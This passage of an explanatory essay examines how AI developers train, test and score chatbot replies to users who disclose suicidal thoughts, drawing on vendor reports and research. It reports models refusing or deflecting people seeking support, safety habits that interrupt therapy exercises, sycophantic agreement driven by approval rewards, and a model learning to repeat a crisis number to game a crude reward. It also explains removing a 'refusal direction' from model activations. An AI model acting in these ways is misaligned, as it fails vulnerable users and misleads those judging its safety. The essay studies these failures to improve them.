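Saltz and Leibowicz divide this work into policy, model and product. For example, a company that adopts the rule "if a user may be suicidal, ask directly" would first write it into a specification. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour.

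Next, clinicians write example replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce those words after similar messages. Examples convey tone and structure well, but a model can copy the gentle opening sentence without learning when to ask the question.

The developer then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several replies to the same conversation. People or another model compare the replies or score them against a rubric, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can prepare the model for situations the examples didn't cover, but the model learns whatever raises the score, including behavior that the people who wrote the policy never intended.

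The product adds further safeguards, such as a *system prompt*, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A classifier that detects signs of risk can trigger a banner with crisis numbers. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. Companies can change these safeguards quickly, but another firm that builds an app on the same model doesn't automatically get them.

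### What the developers report

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI then compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on deliberately difficult conversations. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

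| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies about self-harm and suicide that followed the guides | 77% | 91% |
| No disallowed content when the user expressed intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| No disallowed content when the user asked for self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The first row implies failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI estimated a similar drop of 65% in real use. But both figures measure agreement with OpenAI's own guides, and clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. The other two rows measure only whether the reply avoided forbidden content, so a hard stop would presumably pass.

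OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes training the model to recognize risk that builds up gradually by connecting an ordinary-looking request with earlier signs of distress. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes.

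OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to people's circumstances and following professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

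These values can conflict when a suicidal user asks to change the subject. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should consider how the user might see things after reflection, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as a decision the user has already made. This guidance suits an ambivalent person fairly well. Mowshowitz's main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. That would be a weakness here, because it is often hard to tell whether somebody is in danger.

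*Protecting the well-being of our users*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, describes reinforcement learning that combines people's preferences with data that the company generates from its own idea of Claude's character. A classifier on Claude.ai also checks for possible suicidal ideation, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with local services. Anthropic's help page offers a safety plan and helplines. Anthropic has separate procedures for judging how specific and imminent a risk is when users or third parties report a concern.

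Anthropic measured how often its models responded appropriately, without the system prompt:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversations of several turns | 56% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation partway through | 36% | 91% |

Anthropic has since replaced both models, but the comparison is still useful. They scored almost equally well on the single-message test but 55 percentage points apart on the third test, where they had to continue a conversation that an older Claude had sometimes handled badly.

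Newer models haven't improved steadily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mental health results comparable to those of Opus 5. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it also credited safety instructions in the system prompt with better behaviour on Claude.ai. A system prompt is a reasonable quick fix, but the regression remains for anyone who uses the model through an app without similar instructions.

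Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app rule out instructions for suicide and self-harm. That rule doesn't cover what the model should say to the person who asked.

Developers also increasingly use the same tests. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports that HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, now appears in model cards and technical reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. On its 610 conversations related to mental health, the leading models were statistically tied. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that also covers situations that aren't emergencies. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but if every company trains towards the same rubric, their models will all reproduce its mistakes.

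### Why models refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found that this training can also affect how a model responds to someone asking for support.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide. The difference between the two averages is the "refusal direction". They could then remove the part of the model's activations, *h*, that lay along this direction:

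*h′ = h − (h · d) d*

Here *d* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. In a toy model with two activations, if *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the refusal part and leaves the rest unchanged.

They tried this on the two models that refused most often, using datasets with many refusals. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had refused or deflected 30% to 39% of the suicidal or self-harm posts, depending on the dataset. After the change, it did so less than 1% of the time. The same internal mechanism therefore seems to contribute both to refusing dangerous requests and to turning away suicidal people.

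But the remaining replies were not safer. On posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, the share of Llama's replies with at least one flagged fault, such as ignoring the disclosure or giving inaccurate information, rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. The increase was similar for the other model, Phi-4-mini.

Telling the models what the posts were about often made them more willing to engage but didn't reliably improve what they wrote. Instructions about how to respond worked much better. The researchers gave eight models a protocol developed with clinicians, which covered acknowledging the disclosure, checking immediate safety and helping the person find support. It significantly reduced flagged faults in 22 of 24 comparisons.

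Part of the improvement may come from overlap between the protocol and the rubric, since both call for similar conduct and a language model did the scoring. The study also used single posts and mostly small models, and it put the protocol in the prompt instead of training on it. Still, it is a good reason for developers not to treat fewer refusals as success. The model should refuse to give dangerous help but keep responding to the person.

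### What a crude reward teaches

A crisis number is easy to detect automatically, so developers may be tempted to reward replies that include one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, with a service suited to their country. If the reward depends only on whether the reply contains the number, "Please call 988" scores as high as a careful conversation. Training then doesn't encourage the model to ask questions, and repeating the number is the most reliable way to get the reward.

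A crisis-line number may also protect the company more reliably than it protects the user. OpenAI (2025) listed protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals behind an earlier Model Spec, and the company later cited more than 100 referrals in its defence against the Raine family. Developers have legitimate legal concerns, and California's SB 243 requires a referral protocol, but a referral is a minimum and a poor measure of a response's quality.

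Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, show that safety habits can do harm in the wrong setting. They tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately revisit a painful memory with a therapist's guidance, and on 146 exercises in questioning unhelpful thoughts. The models scored about 0.91 to 1.00 for acknowledging feelings, but at the highest severity three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness.

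The models interrupted the exposure exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis resources. They also declined to challenge distorted beliefs involving self-harm. Leaving such beliefs unchallenged could also matter outside therapy, for instance when someone feels like a burden.

Suhas BN and colleagues blame safety training. That is plausible, but comparing finished models doesn't isolate the cause. Three language models did the scoring, and the scenarios were structured therapy exercises. A general chatbot probably shouldn't guide someone through prolonged exposure therapy alone. An interruption that ruins an exercise might also be right for a user in immediate danger.

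Rewarding user approval causes a different problem by encouraging the model to agree when a user concludes that their situation is hopeless. The updated Spec warns against optimising for immediate approval.

Experts can also rate a reply highly and still find it unsafe. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 expert evaluations of single replies to counselling questions. The experts often rated language models' replies above those of online human therapists on perceived quality, but frequently flagged the models' replies for safety problems such as unauthorised medical advice.

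Training models to agree less has a drawback too. In another Anthropic test, models took over older conversations that might have become sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that the pushback could feel excessive to users. User approval is still worth measuring, because connection seemed to matter on crisis lines, but high approval shouldn't be able to outweigh a dangerous sentence.

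### What to do when a detector is usually wrong

Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 conversations involve a risk of suicide, and that a detector flags 90% of these (its sensitivity) and does not flag 99% of the others (its specificity). The figures are illustrative, though 1,500 in a million matches OpenAI's estimate for weekly users.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
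| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12% of the flagged conversations involve a risk, even though the detector sounds accurate. For each true alarm there are 7.4 false ones.

If every flag triggers a hard stop, 9,985 conversations with people who are not at risk end unnecessarily. Some of these users might be novelists, nurses or bereaved parents, and some will learn not to mention suicide again. The 1,350 people at risk also lose the conversation and are given only a phone number. If the flag triggers a direct question instead, users who are not at risk can answer in a few seconds and carry on. A few will find the question intrusive, but the randomised trials suggest that asking does little or no harm on average.

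Acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the average benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the average burden on somebody who isn't. A direct question could easily meet that standard because the burden is so small. A banner is also a small burden, as long as the conversation continues beneath it. A hard stop is a much larger one, and no study shows that it benefits the people at risk.

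The question also works as a second test. If 70% of the 1,350 people at risk say yes, and 2% of the others give an answer that looks like a yes, the model would have 1,145 apparent disclosures, 83% of them from people at risk. It could then respond with much more confidence.

The other 10,190 users would say no, but 405 of them (4%) would be at risk, about 26 times the rate among all conversations. So the model should accept a "no" without interrogating the user, but stay alert for the rest of the conversation. It also has to notice signs of danger itself, because the detector would miss 150 people.

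### When a good score hides a terrible sentence

A rubric can also subtract points for bad behaviour. Suppose one includes a 5-point penalty for endorsing death, and a reply does almost everything well but then agrees that death would be a relief:

| Criterion | Points available | Reply that endorses death | Plain direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly about suicide | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledges the user's pain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
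| Names a crisis service | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Suggests a practical step towards safety | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Invites the user to keep talking | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Endorses death | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | | 5 | 3 |

Training on these scores would reward the reply that endorses death more than the question "Are you thinking of killing yourself?", which is incomplete but much safer.

A bigger penalty would help, but it would have to be more than 9 points to put a reply that earned all 12 points and endorsed death below the plain question. It would also have to grow whenever someone added a criterion. An automatic fail is simpler because a reply that endorses death gets no credit for anything else in it. With a failing score of 0, the plain question scores 3 points higher.

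A failing score of zero may not be low enough, because model judges miss some harmful behaviour, as Bentley and colleagues found. If a judge missed 30% of endorsements, the ten-point reply would still average 3 points, the same as the plain question. With a failing score of −10, it would average −4. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and fail a reply for saying "it makes sense that you're exhausted", which would teach the model to be cold. Clinicians should check a sample of the automatic fails.

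Models should still earn partial credit for meeting other criteria. Rein and colleagues found that the median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, so rewarding only perfect replies would give most models very little to learn from.

To decide whether a model is ready for release, developers should also set a separate limit on how often it fails, and no average score should make up for exceeding that limit. An automatic fail in training isn't enough for this decision. A model that earned 12 points in 99% of conversations and 0 for endorsing death in the other 1% would average 11.88 and outscore a model that never endorsed death but averaged 11.5.

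### Proposed training targets

The evidence supports some training targets much better than others.

| Target | Main evidence | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourage suicide, argue against a reason to live, help with a method or plan, or discourage the user from telling others | Prosecutions, research on ambivalence, chat logs | Firm, although nobody knows how often such replies contribute to a death |
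| Withhold dangerous help without abandoning the person | *Risk and Refusal*, crisis-line practice | Fairly well supported, but indirectly |
| Ask directly when the signals are unclear | Randomised trials of asking | Good evidence of safety; when to ask is a judgment call |
| Score whole conversations | Developers' results, tests that add earlier messages | Well supported; how to combine the scores is a judgment call |
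| After a refusal, ask what stands in the way and keep checking on safety | Gatekeeper practice, crisis-line research | Mostly a judgment call |

A model should automatically fail if it breaks an absolute limit, and the tests for this need to be very large. If a model has no failures in *n* independent conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. The test should include stories, requests for help with goodbye messages and users who ask the model to agree with them, because a model can easily pass 30,000 simple conversations.

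The training set needs conversations in which the model should ask directly about suicide and others in which asking would be strange. Otherwise the model may learn to ask everyone who mentions a sad film. It should ask when someone who has just described losing their home says "I can't do this anymore," but usually not when someone says it about a spreadsheet. Developers have to decide how readily the model should ask, and because asking does little harm, they should tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Training should also reward the model for responding well to the answer.

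When a whole conversation is scored, breaking an absolute limit even once, such as by endorsing suicide, should fail it, even after 40 excellent replies. A crisis number given at the start should still count later, so that the model isn't rewarded for repeating it. Some training conversations should begin with mistakes already made, as Anthropic's did in testing, so that the model learns to recover. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 adversarial conversations with one model, each about 40 exchanges long. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often sycophantic engagement. Because these were deliberate attempts to break the model, they don't give a normal failure rate, but they do show failures that a short test can miss.

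The target for how the model should behave after a user refuses a referral is the least certain. The rubric could reward the model for asking once what is stopping the user, and give no credit for the number of referrals it makes. The limit of one question is a guess. Developers should change this part of the rubric first if experiments show what users do after different replies.

### The case for more caution, especially with minors

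The advantage of a hard stop is that the company knows exactly what the user will read. A model that continues may say something terrible an hour later, when its safeguards have weakened. This argument is strongest for small or poorly tested models. Removing refusals from two such models in *Risk and Refusal* generally made their replies worse, so a developer who can't make a model engage safely might reasonably show a fixed message and a direct link to a human counsellor. But the developer should try a clinician-developed protocol first, since one improved the same models so much.

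The case for caution is stronger with minors because they are less experienced, their parents are responsible for them, and there is less evidence that safety planning works for them than for adults. OpenAI's separate principles for users under 18 call for extra care with self-harm, suicide and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Anthropic goes further by requiring Claude.ai users to be adults.

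Outside testers doubt that current products are suitable for teenagers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found failures in five key areas. The group also advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. It praised Claude's crisis resources but found that Claude couldn't reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. These tests don't measure what happens to teenagers afterwards, but they are a fair reason to doubt that a good crisis message makes the whole product safe.

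Models should still ask minors about suicide, since the high-school experiment found no sign that asking did harm. A more cautious model could ask sooner, end romantic role-play, limit long sessions and try earlier to involve an adult the young person trusts. That adult won't always be a parent, because home may be part of the danger. Automatic alerts to parents could protect some teenagers but lead others to say nothing, and how to balance these effects is a judgment call.

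Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. If a 15-year-old reveals their age while describing a plan to die that night, the model should help them reach someone before Anthropic disables the account.
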